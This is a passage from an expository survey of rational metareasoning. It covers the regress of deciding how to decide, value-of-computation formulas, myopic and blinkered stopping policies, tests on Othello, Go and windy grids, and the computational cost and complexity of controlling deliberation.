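Icard, who treats thinking as a way of asking oneself questions, requires an agent's present estimate to equal the average of the estimates it might reach by thinking, weighted by how likely it is to reach each one. The doctor expects to arrive at either 90% or 30%, with equal chances, so her present estimate must be 60%. She can be sure that thinking will change her estimate without knowing in which direction. If the average were 75%, she should already prefer B to A.

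Given the doctor's probabilities at the time, A was the better treatment and acting at once was the better way to decide, so the two no longer conflict. A colleague who reviews the case and finds the list can still say that the doctor knew enough to choose B. Both judgements seem right, and they differ over whether the doctor's knowledge includes what she had not yet brought to mind.

Dynamic probabilities do not by themselves end the regress. Hacking's advice to round off the cost of the last level fails for the doctor, because half a minute of reflection loses 7.5 points, while acting and thinking differ by only 5. Icard points out that the regress returns if an agent may also ask how to decide how to think, and so on at every higher level.

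Icard's remedy is a monitor that chooses only whether to think or act. It runs whenever the agent faces a decision. If it selects thinking, the agent picks a question to ask itself, which may be about how to settle an earlier question. Once the agent has an answer, even "I am not sure", the monitor runs again. There is no limit on how many levels of such questions the agent can ask, but it never deliberates about whether to run the monitor, which works like a reflex and responds to a few simple cues. For the doctor, a fast fall in the patient's blood pressure might trigger action. Icard offers this as a plausible sketch and leaves testing it to future work.

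### Lin's condition for stopping

A reflex can explain how deliberation stops without making it rational to stop. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin observes that people in daily life do stop at some finite point, and asks what would make this rational. In outline, he argues that deliberation has to end after finitely many steps, and that the agent is justified in ending it when further deliberation about how to decide no longer obviously dominates one of the available acts. The agent doesn't need to show that stopping is best, so the justification doesn't require another level of deliberation.

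In the usual sense, one option dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. Thinking for a minute does not dominate giving A at once, because it leads to 75% instead of 70% if the patient does not take the medicine, but only 55% if the patient does. The doctor can see this without calculating averages, so she may stop. This is a clear advantage over level separation, under which she had to compare averages for stopping to be rational.

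Read strictly, however, the condition can let an agent stop too early. Suppose each minute of delay subtracted only 5 points. Thinking first would then lead to 85% or 65%, an average of 75%, which is better than 70%. It still would not dominate giving A at once, so the doctor could stop even though a minute of thought would improve the average result. A looser sense of "dominates" might avoid this, but the doctor would then have to estimate the averages again.

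Lin suggests that the result offers a new way to look at both standard Bayesian theory and the newer theory of adaptive rationality. Bayesian theory, roughly, requires an agent's choices to fit its own beliefs and desires. Adaptive rationality assesses a rule of thumb by how well it works in the environment where the agent uses it. The condition for stopping seems to give neither theory automatic priority. A doctor could calculate expected utilities, or she could follow the rule "if the patient is getting worse, give the usual treatment". She can be asked why she decided that way in either case, and either method can be a reasonable place to stop if she has no obviously better alternative one level up.

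### Whether the agent needs a reason for stopping

Suppose the doctor stopped out of habit. On an internalist view, stopping was rational only if she had a reason for it that was available to her at the time. On an externalist view, a reliable habit can be enough, whether or not she knows it is reliable.

Lin's condition leans towards internalism if "obviously" means obvious to the agent. A thoughtless doctor would then meet it easily, because further deliberation never seems obviously better to her. A stricter internalist might demand a positive reason for stopping, such as a well-founded belief that her habit serves patients well in emergencies. But one can then ask what supports that belief and whether she examined it for long enough. These questions would form a regress of reasons even if they took no time to answer.

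An externalist can end this regress by pointing to the habit's track record. Icard's monitor fits this view well, because a reflex can be reliable without being based on reasons. But a doctor may have an excellent habit by luck. Two doctors might stop deliberating at the same moments and have patients who do equally well, though one has checked her results for years and the other has never wondered about them. If reliability is enough, both stop rationally, but many people would hesitate to say so of the second.

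Epistemologists have a parallel dispute about whether facts outside a believer's view can justify a belief. Laurence BonJour argued against externalism, the view that they can. In *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, Zalabardo replies that BonJour's arguments pose no real challenge to externalism because they rely on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. If this reply also applies to decisions, the second doctor's lack of curiosity may be a fault without making it irrational for her to stop deliberating.

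*Metanormative Regress*, a more recent paper by Tarsney on a neighbouring regress, concludes that some externalism is unavoidable. It considers people who are uncertain about basic principles of right action. They might follow the principle they think most probable, or weigh the principles against one another, but they may also be uncertain which of these to do. Tarsney argues that the regress ends only if at least one norm binds everyone regardless of what they believe about norms. He gives this role to the enkratic principle, roughly that people should act on their own view of what they ought to do, and leaves moral principles open to doubt. The drawback is that the enkratic principle binds even someone who sincerely rejects it. This regress comes from uncertainty, not from the time and effort that thinking takes, so it would arise even if the doctor had all day. The enkratic principle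 also does not specify how long she should spend forming her view.

The disagreement over the two doctors looks less stark if one asks what the verdict is for. Icard separates three uses of decision theory: designing an agent, assessing it, and helping it to deliberate. A hospital that trains doctors is close to being a designer, and a reliable habit is enough for its purposes. A reviewer may later say that the doctor should have given B, even if she could not have worked this out in time, because the criticism may improve how she treats the next patient. Icard compares this to a maze, where there is little point in blaming people for not finding the way out at the first attempt, but it is still useful to show them the right path afterwards. While the doctor is deciding, however, she can use only the methods she knows how to follow.

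A habit's reliability also depends on the cases it is applied to. If the doctor moved to a ward where each minute of delay lost 5 points instead of 15, acting at once would become the worse policy for the same choice of treatments. An internalist would expect her to notice the difference and reconsider. An externalist could say that her habit stopped being rational when she changed wards, even if she had no idea anything was wrong.

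## The value of one more computation

The doctor's habit fails on the new ward because it doesn't take into account what a minute of thought would gain or lose there. If thinking took no time, it would raise the average chance of success from 70% to 80% on both wards, because she would always give the better treatment. But a minute's delay lowers that chance by 15 percentage points on the first ward and 5 on the second, so the net value of thinking is −5 points on the first and +5 on the second.

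The same calculation gives the value of a piece of information. In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard asked how much someone should pay to learn a fact before making a choice. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) treats the value of a computation as the analogous quantity for information gained by thinking. In both cases, the information is valuable only if it might change what the agent does. A weather forecast has no value to someone who will take an umbrella regardless. Hay and colleagues trace this way of valuing computations to independent 1968 proposals by J. E. Matheson and I. J. Good. Good wanted to use it to control a chess program's search.

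### Russell and Wefald's formula

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, turned the idea into a working method for game-playing programs, in which every step of the search is a decision in the same sense as a move on the board. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises the version in their 1991 book. Let α be the action that looks best now, and α_S the action that will look best after a computation S. Then:

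value of S = expected value of [U(α_S) − U(α)] − cost of the time S takes

Both utilities, U(α_S) and U(α), are the estimates the agent will have after the computation. This matters when the computation lowers the estimate for the action the agent already favours. Suppose a chess player's analysis shows that her favourite move is weaker than she thought but still better than the others. Her estimate of her prospects falls, but she plays the same move, so the benefit is zero and she has lost only the time.

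The formula also assumes that a delay reduces the value of every action by the same amount, and that this amount depends only on how long the computation lasts. The doctor's case meets both assumptions, since each minute reduces the value of both treatments equally. If delay harmed only treatment B, she could not subtract a single amount for time and would have to work out the effect on each treatment separately.

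Suppose a program scores its best move at 60 and the next best at 50. Further analysis of the second move would raise its score to 80 with probability 0.25, lower it to 20 with probability 0.25, and otherwise leave it at 50. Only the rise to 80 would change the program's choice, and the change would gain 20 points, so the expected benefit is 0.25 × 20 = 5. Analysing the best move can also be worthwhile. If its score would become 80 or 40 with equal probability, the program would switch to the second move if the score fell to 40 and gain 10 points, so the expected benefit is 0.5 × 10 = 5. In each case the analysis is worthwhile if the time it takes would lose the program fewer than 5 points.

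When the new score can take any value, an integral replaces the sum. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper that first appeared in 1990, writes the benefit of analysing a move other than the favourite as

∫ (x − m) p(x) dx, taken over all x above m,

where m is the favourite's score and p(x) is the probability density of the other move's new score. The program has to get p from somewhere. Russell's programs used statistics, gathered from Othello positions, on how the score of a position compares with the scores of the positions one move further on.

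### One step at a time

The value of a computation also depends on which computations might follow it. A chess player may look briefly at a sacrifice only because she will have time to look harder if it seems promising. Calculating this value exactly would require considering every possible later sequence of computations, which is usually far more work than choosing a move.

Russell and Wefald avoid this with two assumptions. Under the meta-greedy assumption, the controller compares individual steps instead of planning sequences of them. Under the single-step assumption, it estimates each step's value as if the program had to move immediately afterwards. A controller could use the first assumption without the second by choosing one step at a time but including what later steps might add in each step's value.

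Using both assumptions, the program MGSS* repeatedly takes the search step with the highest value and updates its scores. When no remaining step has a positive value, it plays the move that looks best.

The single-step assumption can make a program stop deliberating too early. Suppose the two best moves again score 60 and 50, but one step of analysis can shift a score by at most 8 points. No single step can change the choice, so every step has a negative value and the program moves at once, even though two steps might have raised the second move to 66. Russell and Wefald themselves show that the assumption is "untenable in general". Frank's survey of such methods, *Rational partial state-graph search*, describes the effect on MGSS*, which in practice has to stop once no single position in its search tree could change its choice of move.

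### The Othello test

Russell and Wefald tested MGSS* at Othello against a program that used alpha-beta search, then the standard method. Alpha-beta search looks a fixed number of moves ahead and skips lines of play that cannot affect the result. Both programs scored positions with the same function. MGSS* won clearly while examining significantly fewer positions, even though it relied on an assumption that its designers knew to be false.

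Russell's 1990 paper gives scores for a successor, MGSS2. The earlier program always examined all the replies to a position together, whereas MGSS2 could examine one reply and then decide whether to look at another. Russell adjusted the assumed cost of time until MGSS2 played at least as well as its opponent, then compared how many positions each had examined. Against alpha-beta search to a depth of two moves, each program won eight games, with MGSS2 examining 9,280 positions and its opponent 44,866. Against a depth of six, MGSS2 won six games and lost two, examining 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4,640,323, about one-sixtieth as many.

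Eight games can't establish which program is stronger, since a player would win at least six of eight against an equal opponent about one time in seven. The difference in positions is much too large to be chance. Some of it comes from a quick test for irrelevant positions, where no change in the position's score could alter which move looks best. Suppose the favourite scores 60, while the opponent's best reply to another move holds that move to 30 and the second-best reply would hold it to 40. Analysing the second-best reply cannot raise the move's score, because the opponent still has the better one. Analysing the best reply can raise the score to 40 at most, which is still below 60. The program can therefore ignore everything that follows from either reply without estimating any probabilities.

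Frank cautions that a better result for a given number of positions does not imply a better result for a given amount of computing time. The scores do not measure the time the program spent choosing its steps, which is its control cost.

### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

Hay and colleagues, whose group includes Russell, drop the single-step assumption and treat the whole course of deliberation as one problem. In their Markov decision process, described earlier, each computation costs c, and the action "stop" gives the agent the option with the highest estimated utility. If N is the number of computations the agent has run by then, the value of a policy is

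E[best estimated utility at stopping − cN],

where E stands for the average over everything the computations might reveal.

The limit on the average number of computations, mentioned at the start, follows from this expression. The agent could always stop at once and take the option that already looks best, so an optimal policy must do at least as well. Computing can improve the choice by at most the value of perfect information. Under an optimal policy, the average deduction for computations, c times the average of N, therefore cannot exceed that value, and dividing by c gives the limit. A policy that ran infinitely many computations on average would have an infinitely negative value, so an optimal policy stops with probability 1.

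The limit applies only to the average. Hay and colleagues give an example in which an optimal policy can compute for longer than the decision is worth. One option succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Each simulated success of the second option doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate and each simulated failure halves them, so the evidence depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures.

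Suppose a simulation costs 0.005. The best policy is then to continue until the difference reaches 2 in either direction. After two simulations the difference is back at 0 with probability 4/9. (Hay and colleagues give one third, but one success and one failure, in either order, have a probability of 2 × 1/3 × 2/3.) In that case the agent knows exactly as much as it did at the start. It cannot recover the 0.01 that the two simulations cost, so if it was right to begin, it is right to continue.

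Learning the exact success rate would be worth 0.083 here, about the cost of 17 simulations. Roughly one run in 650 is still level after 16 simulations and must continue to at least 18, at a cost of 0.09. Runs have no maximum length, because the difference can return to 0 any number of times, but long runs quickly become very rare. An agent that limited the total cost of its simulations to 0.083 would do slightly worse on average, because it would sometimes stop when another simulation was worth running.

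### Why the myopic policy stops too early

Hay and colleagues call the combination of Russell and Wefald's two assumptions the myopic policy. An agent following it values each computation as if it were the last one allowed, and stops when no computation valued this way is worth its cost. They prove that whenever the myopic policy has the agent compute, the optimal policy does too.

If running one computation and then stopping is better than stopping now, stopping now cannot be optimal, because the agent could run that computation and then stop, or do something better after seeing the result. The myopic policy computes only when this condition holds, so its only possible mistake about stopping is to stop too early. It can still choose the wrong computation to run.

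A related theorem shows that the optimal policy stops now if the myopic policy would stop in the present state and in every state the agent could reach from it. This makes the myopic policy useful for finding a point beyond which even the optimal policy never computes.

#### A worked example

Suppose an agent can choose between a known option worth 0.5 and an unknown one worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The unknown option's success rate is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Each simulation, or sample, produces one success or failure at that rate and reduces the agent's payoff by 0.001. After s successes in n samples, the estimated rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

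Before any samples, the estimate is 1/2, the same as the known option. A success would raise it to 2/3. A failure would lower it to 1/3, and the agent would then take the known option instead. The two results are equally likely, so the agent expects 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5833 after one sample. This is 0.0833 more than it expects without the sample, a gain of about 83 times the sample's cost.

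The myopic policy assigns no value to a second sample. After a first failure, a success would only raise the unknown option's estimate back to 1/2, tying it with the known option. After a first success, a failure would lower the estimate to 1/2, so the agent would lose nothing by staying with the unknown option. Because no single further result can make a switch worthwhile, the policy stops after one sample, whatever the result.

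The optimal policy keeps sampling after a first failure. The chance that the next two samples both succeed is then 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and two successes would raise the estimate to 3/5, which is 0.1 better than the known option. The two samples therefore have an expected benefit of about 0.017 and cost at most 0.002.

Even a fixed number of samples does better than the myopic policy here:

| What the agent does | Average worth of its choice | Cost of samples | Net result |
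|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at once | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Follows the myopic policy (one sample) | 0.583 | 0.001 | 0.582 |
| Always takes three samples | 0.600 | 0.003 | 0.597 |
| Always takes nine samples | 0.614 | 0.009 | 0.605 |
| Learns the success rate for free | 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 |

Nine is the best fixed number. The optimal policy does at least as well, because it can adjust the number to the results as they come in.

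Two of Hay and colleagues' limits apply to it. The first is on the length of a run. After n samples, one more sample is worth at most 0.25/(n + 3) before subtracting its cost, and it reaches that maximum when the two options are level. The maximum is the 0.0833 above when n = 0, and it falls to 0.001, exactly the cost of a sample, when n = 247. From then on, no single sample can be worth more than it costs, whatever the earlier results. The myopic policy would stop in all those states, so by the second theorem the optimal policy does too, and it never takes more than 247 samples.

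The other limit is on the average number of samples. Samples reveal only the unknown option's success rate. Knowing that rate would raise the expected result from 0.5 to 0.625, so the expected number of samples is at most 0.125/0.001 = 125. Read literally, the value of perfect information is the value of knowing whether the option will succeed on this occasion. That value is 0.25, which would allow 250 samples, but even unlimited sampling would leave the outcome uncertain.

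The table shows that the true average number of samples is much lower than the general bound. The optimal policy nets at least 0.6046 on average, the unrounded result of always taking nine samples, and its final choice cannot be worth more than 0.625 on average. Sampling can therefore reduce its average payoff by at most about 0.0204, which corresponds to about 20 samples. The general bound is valid but loose because it allows sampling to use up the whole benefit of deliberation.

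### Why rules for gambling do not fit

Many programs instead choose their simulations using rules from the theory of bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to win as much as possible over many pulls. The gambler must balance trying unfamiliar machines against playing the one that has paid best so far.

A popular solution, UCB1, gives each machine a score equal to its average payout plus a bonus, and pulls the machine with the highest score. The bonus is a constant times √(2 log N / n), where N is the total number of pulls and n is the number for that machine, so a machine's score slowly rises while other machines are being pulled. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (Sezener and Dayan, 2020) describes how UCT applies this rule to Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), in which a program plans by simulating random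 continuations of a game. UCT treats the available moves at each position in the tree as slot machines and uses UCB1 to choose among them.

The gambler loses money by pulling a bad machine, but a program loses nothing extra by simulating a bad move, because a simulated defeat takes about as much computing time as a simulated victory. Only the quality of the move it finally plays matters. UCB1 nevertheless directs simulations away from moves with low current estimates, a policy suited to gambling. Sezener concludes that UCT explores less than it should for choosing a single move. Simulating the moves it neglects may show that the current favourite is a mistake.

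Bandit rules also lack a "stop" action because they were designed for endless sequences of pulls. A program that uses one therefore needs a separate rule for when to play its move.

For a standard class of bandit problems, the mathematician John Gittins proved that the gambler can play optimally by giving each machine a score based only on its own record and always pulling the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues point out that no such scheme works for computations in general, because the value of investigating one option can depend on the others.

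In their example, option A is equally likely to be worth 1.5 or −1.5, option B is equally likely to be worth 1.75 or 0.25, and option C has a known value. Finding out the value of A or B costs 0.2. Suppose C is worth 0. B looks best, with an average of 1, and finding out its value would not change the choice, because even 0.25 beats the averages of the other two. Finding out A's value has an average benefit of 0.25, because half the time A is 0.5 better than B's average, so the agent should investigate A first. Now suppose C is worth 1. If B turns out to be worth 0.25, the agent can take C instead and be 0.75 better off, so finding out B's value has an average benefit of 0.375. The agent should investigate B first, although nothing about A or B has changed. Allowing for a second investigation does not change which option to investigate first in either case.

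Hay and colleagues compared UCB1 with rules based on the estimated benefit of sampling, using simulated choices among 25 options and the same fixed budgets for every rule, from 200 samples to about 2,000. UCB1 always did considerably worse. Since every rule had to use its whole budget, the comparison tested which samples the rules chose, not when they stopped.

### Looking further ahead in one direction

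The blinkered policy is Hay and colleagues' compromise between the myopic policy and the optimal one. An agent using it considers any number of further computations, as long as they all concern the same option. For each option in turn, the agent treats the best of the others as having a fixed value and solves the resulting two-option problem. It then runs the computation that looks most valuable, or stops if none is worth its cost.

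The blinkered policy works when each computation gives information about only one option. Its estimate of a computation's value is then at least as high as the myopic estimate and no higher than the true value. The worked example has only one option to investigate, so the blinkered policy is optimal there and would continue after a first failure.

The blinkered policy can still miss a benefit that depends on analysing two options. Suppose move A scores 60 and move B scores 50, and analysis could not lower A below 56 or raise B above 58. Analysing either move alone cannot change the choice, so the policy stops, even though analysing both might show that B is worth 58 and A only 56.

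Hay and colleagues compared several policies on problems with 25 unknown options, over a wide range of costs per sample. They scored each policy by how far its chosen option fell short of the best one, plus the cost of its samples. The blinkered policy clearly did best. Lowering the cost per sample eventually stopped improving the myopic policy's results, because it quickly reached positions in which no single sample could change its choice. UCB1 chose poor samples even with a good stopping rule.

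Games raise a further difficulty, because a player can also think before later moves. Sezener and Dayan illustrate this with two rooms, one with two boxes and the other with five. The player chooses a room and then chooses one box to keep. Suppose each box is equally likely to hold $100 or nothing. If the player must choose a box blindly, each room is worth $50. If the player can look inside the boxes after entering, the first room is worth $75 and the second about $97.

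Sezener and Dayan distinguish two estimates of value. A static value assumes no further thought after the present decision, while a dynamic value assumes that later thought will resolve all the remaining uncertainty. For an agent with a limited number of computations, the true value lies between the two. Policies that chose the computation expected to most increase one of these values outperformed several standard forms of tree search. However, these policies deduct no cost for a computation and stop only when no computation has any value. Sezener and Dayan also considered searching ahead through sequences of computations, but they note that this would add another meta level and make the problem even harder.

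### The test at Go

A Go program does not start with reliable probabilities for how good each move is, so it cannot calculate the benefit of a simulation as in the worked example. Hay and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on it, using a standard inequality for how far an average of random samples is likely to be from the truth. If the favourite has won a fraction X of its simulations, and a rival has won a fraction Y of its n simulations, the benefit per further simulation of the rival is at most

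2(1 − X)/n × exp(−1.37 (X − Y)² n).

With X = 0.6 and Y = 0.5, this limit is about 0.002 after 100 simulations of the rival move and about one billionth after 1,000. The program simulates the move with the highest limit and stops when every limit is below a threshold. It uses this rule only to choose its next move. For positions further down the tree it uses UCT, because Hay and colleagues had no better method to propose.

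They built the rule into Pachi, a strong Go program, and played the modified version against Pachi's ordinary UCT engine on a 9 × 9 board, running each experiment 1,000 times. Each program received between 5,000 and 15,000 simulations per move and could save unused ones for its next move. With a threshold of one millionth, the new rule was almost always better than UCT, and it won 64% of games at 10,000 simulations per move. The advantage was greatest at intermediate budgets. With too few simulations, stopping early led to poor moves, and with plenty of them, saving some helped little later.

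The threshold serves as c. Hay and colleagues chose it by playing trial games, not by measuring seconds or electricity, because they doubted that anyone could accurately estimate how much a simulation saved now would add to a later move. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, Hay also uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find control rules for the board game Hex.

Whether c is a price or a threshold, it covers running a simulation but not choosing it. In the worked example, an agent can find the optimal policy by starting at the limit of 247 samples and working backwards through every possible combination of successes and failures. There are about 30,000 combinations, and halving c would roughly quadruple that number. The agent would do all this work to control a run that averages no more than about 20 samples, and would not count any of the work in the cost of the decision.

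## What the controller itself costs

The simplest remedy is to include the controller's work in the agent's costs. Suppose each decision about whether to take another sample costs m, and each sample costs c. The current decision's m is already spent by the time the agent makes it, so continuing costs c for the sample plus m for the next decision, or c + m. The rest of the calculation stays the same. If c and m are both 0.001, continuing costs 0.002, and the ceiling in the earlier example with one known and one unknown option falls from 247 samples to 122.

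The charge also affects whether the agent should have a controller at all. An agent that always takes nine samples makes no control decisions and pays only for the samples. Working backwards from each ceiling gives the average result of the best possible controller for comparison:

| What the agent does | Charge per control decision | Average net result |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes nine samples | none | 0.6046 |
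| Follows the best policy, with free control | 0 | 0.6105 |
| Follows the best policy, paying for each decision to continue | 0.001 | 0.6040 |
| Follows the best policy, paying for the decision to stop as well | 0.001 | 0.6030 |

With no penalty for control, the agent gains 0.0059 from being able to adjust the number of samples. A penalty of 0.001 applies several times in each run, so the total exceeds that gain. The fixed rule of nine samples then beats the best possible controller.

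### When a fixed charge ends the regress

The regress ends here if the agent knows m in advance, if m is small compared with the improvement that control brings, and if the agent never deliberates about whether to incur it. A controller that looks up its next step in a precomputed table comes close to meeting these conditions, since every look-up takes about the same short time. Some language-model agents also account for the controller's own computation. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), for example, counts the controller's model calls and the workers' calls against one budget.

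The charge covers consulting the table, not producing it. Even at a cost of 0.002, the table has about 7,600 entries. Hay and colleagues recommend computing the optimal policy mainly when each simulation is costly or the decision is critical. Sezener and Dayan similarly say their own methods may be worth using only if simulations are very costly. Hay and colleagues also acknowledge that a fixed cost per computation is a simplification.

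A fixed charge no longer works when m varies from problem to problem. Suppose control costs 0.0001 per decision on half of the agent's problems and 0.0019 on the other half, so the average is still 0.001. An agent that can't tell the two kinds apart should always take nine samples, for an average of 0.6046. If it could tell them apart, it would use the controller on the low-cost problems, netting about 0.6096, and take nine samples on the others. Its average would rise to about 0.6071, so knowing which kind it faces is worth about 0.0025. But finding out may take work, and deciding whether to do that work is a further control decision that m does not cover. The agent could run the controller once and time it, but this helps only if later decisions on the same problem cost about the same.

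How much m varies depends on what the controller has to do. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) objects, much as Conlisk did, that including the cost of evaluation creates a new and typically harder problem.

### Thinking while the world moves on

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Christopher Lin and colleagues (2015), works out how much harder the new problem is. (This is a different Lin from the one whose stopping condition came up earlier.) The paper considers agents that alternate between planning and acting, such as a Mars rover deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches. Planning for longer usually gives the rover a better course of action, but it uses power and leaves less time before the storm arrives.

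In the sampling example, thinking has a fixed cost and doesn't change the options. Christopher Lin and colleagues instead treat thinking as an action in the world, called NOP ("no operation"). Its effect depends on the problem. A rover stays where it is while it thinks, but a drone must either use power to hold its position or drift with the wind. The cost of thinking can therefore vary from place to place, and the agent may finish thinking in a different place from where it started.

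The planning program is represented as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one instruction at a time. Its configuration consists of the symbols on the tape, its position on the tape and its internal state, which together are enough to resume it after a pause. At each step, the agent can either carry out the action the planner currently recommends or choose NOP ("no operation") while the planner executes one more instruction.

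Each state in the metalevel decision process pairs a state of the world with a configuration of the planner. If the world has 100 states and the planner passes through 1,000 configurations, the metalevel process has up to 100,000 states. The agent aims to reach its goal at the lowest expected total cost of acting and thinking.

Christopher Lin and colleagues prove that solving this metalevel process takes time at most polynomial in the time the planner needs to solve the original problem. Roughly, the extra work grows no faster than some fixed power of the original work. To prove this, they run the planner to the end and record every configuration it enters. They combine these configurations with the states of the world to build the metalevel process, then solve it with a standard method whose running time is polynomial in the size of the process.

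Polynomial growth in the amount of metareasoning is better than exponential growth, but the amount can still be large. If the exponent were 2, planning that took a million steps could need a trillion steps of metareasoning. Christopher Lin and colleagues conclude that optimal metareasoning is "utterly impractical", for three reasons.

Metareasoning can take appreciably more computation than planning, in which case the agent must divide its time between the two. Deciding how to divide it is a problem for meta-metareasoning, which will take even more computation. The regress then returns, with more computation needed at each level.

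The construction in the proof also runs the planner to completion, so by the time the agent has set up the problem of how long to plan, it may already have the finished plan. The proof doesn't show that every construction must work this way, but without further assumptions about the planner, nobody can rule that out.

The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance how the planner will move from one configuration to the next. An agent without this knowledge would have to learn it by trial and error, which makes metareasoning harder still. The theorem therefore measures only the difficulty of optimising with a perfect forecast.

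Even this model, which counts the planner's instructions, omits the work of determining which action a given configuration recommends and of consulting the metalevel policy at each step. The cost of that consultation is m in the sampling example.

### Control problems that are hard in themselves

Controlling deliberation can be computationally hard even when the controller has a narrow job. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, examined three tasks that most controllers must do in some form and found all of them hard in general.

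Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the work of solving it grows with its size. A problem is NP-hard if a method that always solved it in polynomial time would also give polynomial-time methods for a large family of well-known puzzles, for which nobody has found one. One such puzzle is the knapsack problem, which is to pack a bag with the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit.

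#### Sharing time among several problems

A newspaper company receives its orders at midnight and must send out delivery trucks in three cities at five in the morning. It has a usable set of routes for each city, and a computer can improve each set given more time. Suppose the company knows exactly how much any amount of computing time would save it in each city.

In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, the best use of five hours is to spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5. With six hours, the company should spend all of them on the third city and save 4. The extra hour changes the whole schedule, so the controller can't build a good schedule one hour at a time.

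This problem is NP-hard even though the forecasts are perfect. The proof turns any knapsack problem into a scheduling problem. For example, an item with weight 3 and value 2 becomes a computation that achieves nothing for three steps and then gains one unit in each of the next two. The difficulty comes from the steps that achieve nothing. If each hour spent on a city helped no more than the hour before, the controller could give every hour to the city where it would help most. Returns to computing tend to diminish, but many algorithms have a set-up phase with no improvement, and some improve again after switching to a different search method.

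#### Choosing which option to examine

The next problem is choosing which options to evaluate before picking one. A robot can dig for gold at site A, silver at B or copper at C, or it can avoid the cost of digging and gain 1. Gold is worth 5, silver 3 and copper 2, and a dig that finds nothing is worth 0. The probability of finding gold at A is 1/8, and the probabilities of finding silver at B and copper at C are each 1/2. The silver test takes three units of time and the copper test takes two, and both are always right. The gold test takes two units and is right 14 times in 15.

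If the robot has five units of time, it should test for silver first. If there is silver, it should test for gold, because only gold could still change its choice. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. This plan has an expected value of about 2.28, compared with 1.5 for digging at B without any tests.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing even the first test, which the controller must do before the agent can learn anything, is NP-hard in general. The problem remains NP-hard if each option allows at most one test and every option turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

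#### Choosing questions to identify a situation

The remaining job is to choose questions that will identify the agent's situation. Suppose a robot stands at a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Going down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. Going down or jumping in the wrong place destroys the robot, so it has to know for certain what the gap is before it tries either.

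The robot can check whether it is indoors, drop an object and listen for it to land, or see whether it can walk around the gap. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because only that test can settle the matter by itself. If it has time for two, it should drop the object first and use the result to choose the second test. The best first test depends on how many can follow, and a controller that looks only one step ahead won't account for this.

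This problem is NP-hard even if each situation allows only one answer to every question. If several answers are possible, it is PSPACE-hard. It is then at least as hard as finding the best strategy in certain long games against chance, and most computer scientists believe such problems are harder than the knapsack problem.

These results concern how the work grows in the worst case. A robot with three tests can easily compare every plan, and a larger problem may have some feature that makes it easy. Conitzer and Sandholm say they do not intend the results as an argument against metareasoning. But the results do undermine the assumption that m is small and constant, because a controller that must find the best answer may finish quickly on one problem and take impractically long on another that looks similar.

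### A cheap controller on a windy grid

Christopher Lin and colleagues respond by giving up on finding the optimum. At every step, their controller uses a version of the myopic policy to estimate whether another cycle of thinking is worthwhile.

The controller works with a planner called Bounded RTDP, which simulates trips to the goal and keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of each action. These limits fall as the planner runs, and it recommends the action with the lowest limit. To forecast the next drop in each limit, the controller assumes that it will be some fraction of the last drop, from zero to one, and that this fraction is the same for every action.

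For example, suppose action A has a limit of 20, which fell by 2 in the last cycle, and action B has a limit of 22, which fell by 8. The agent now prefers A because its limit is lower. If the next drops are more than a third as large as the last ones, B's limit will fall below A's. If the next drops are equally likely to be any fraction of the last ones from 0 to 1, the agent expects a limit of 19 if it stays with A and about 17.7 if it thinks for another cycle before choosing. Another cycle is therefore worth about 1.3. If the agent stays where it is while thinking, it should think whenever a cycle costs less than this.

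The forecast needs no training data. The controller considers only the two most promising actions, which keeps its own work roughly proportional to the number of actions available. This limits m but does not make it zero.

Christopher Lin and colleagues tested the controller on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, where winds help or hinder the agent on its way to a goal. To measure the room for improvement, they defined the metareasoning gap as the expected cost of following the agent's initial rule of thumb divided by the expected cost under optimal metareasoning. They could not compute the expected cost under optimal metareasoning, so they used the expected cost of the best plan, leaving out the cost of finding it. The resulting ratio is an upper bound on the gap.

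| Test world | Cost with the initial rule | Cost with the best plan | Upper limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random winds, varying the cost of thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Random winds, varying the cost of acting | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Thinking and acting very expensive at the start | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Agent drifts while thinking, few ways to recover | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| Agent drifts while thinking, more ways to recover | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

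Each method ran 1,000 times in each setting. The simpler methods included thinking for a fixed number of cycles at the start and thinking with a fixed probability at each step. In the world with random winds, the controller beat even the best-tuned of these at every combination of costs. In the world with the expensive start, thinking or acting in the first cell cost 100, about ten times as much as elsewhere. The controller learned little there, moved away quickly and thought in cells where thinking cost less.

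The controller did poorly in the first world where the agent drifts while thinking. Most of the winds there blow away from the goal, so thinking for one to three cycles at the start and then never again was close to optimal. The controller did well in many runs, but sometimes the wind carried the agent into a cell it had never visited. The controller then had no earlier drops to base a forecast on, so it made the agent think for another cycle, and the wind carried the agent into another unfamiliar cell. The controller did much better when the researchers added a wind along the top of the grid that could carry a stray agent back towards the goal.

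These scores account for each cycle of thinking and each move, but not for the computation behind the controller's own estimates. Those estimates were designed to take little computation, so the omission probably matters less here than it would for an optimal controller.

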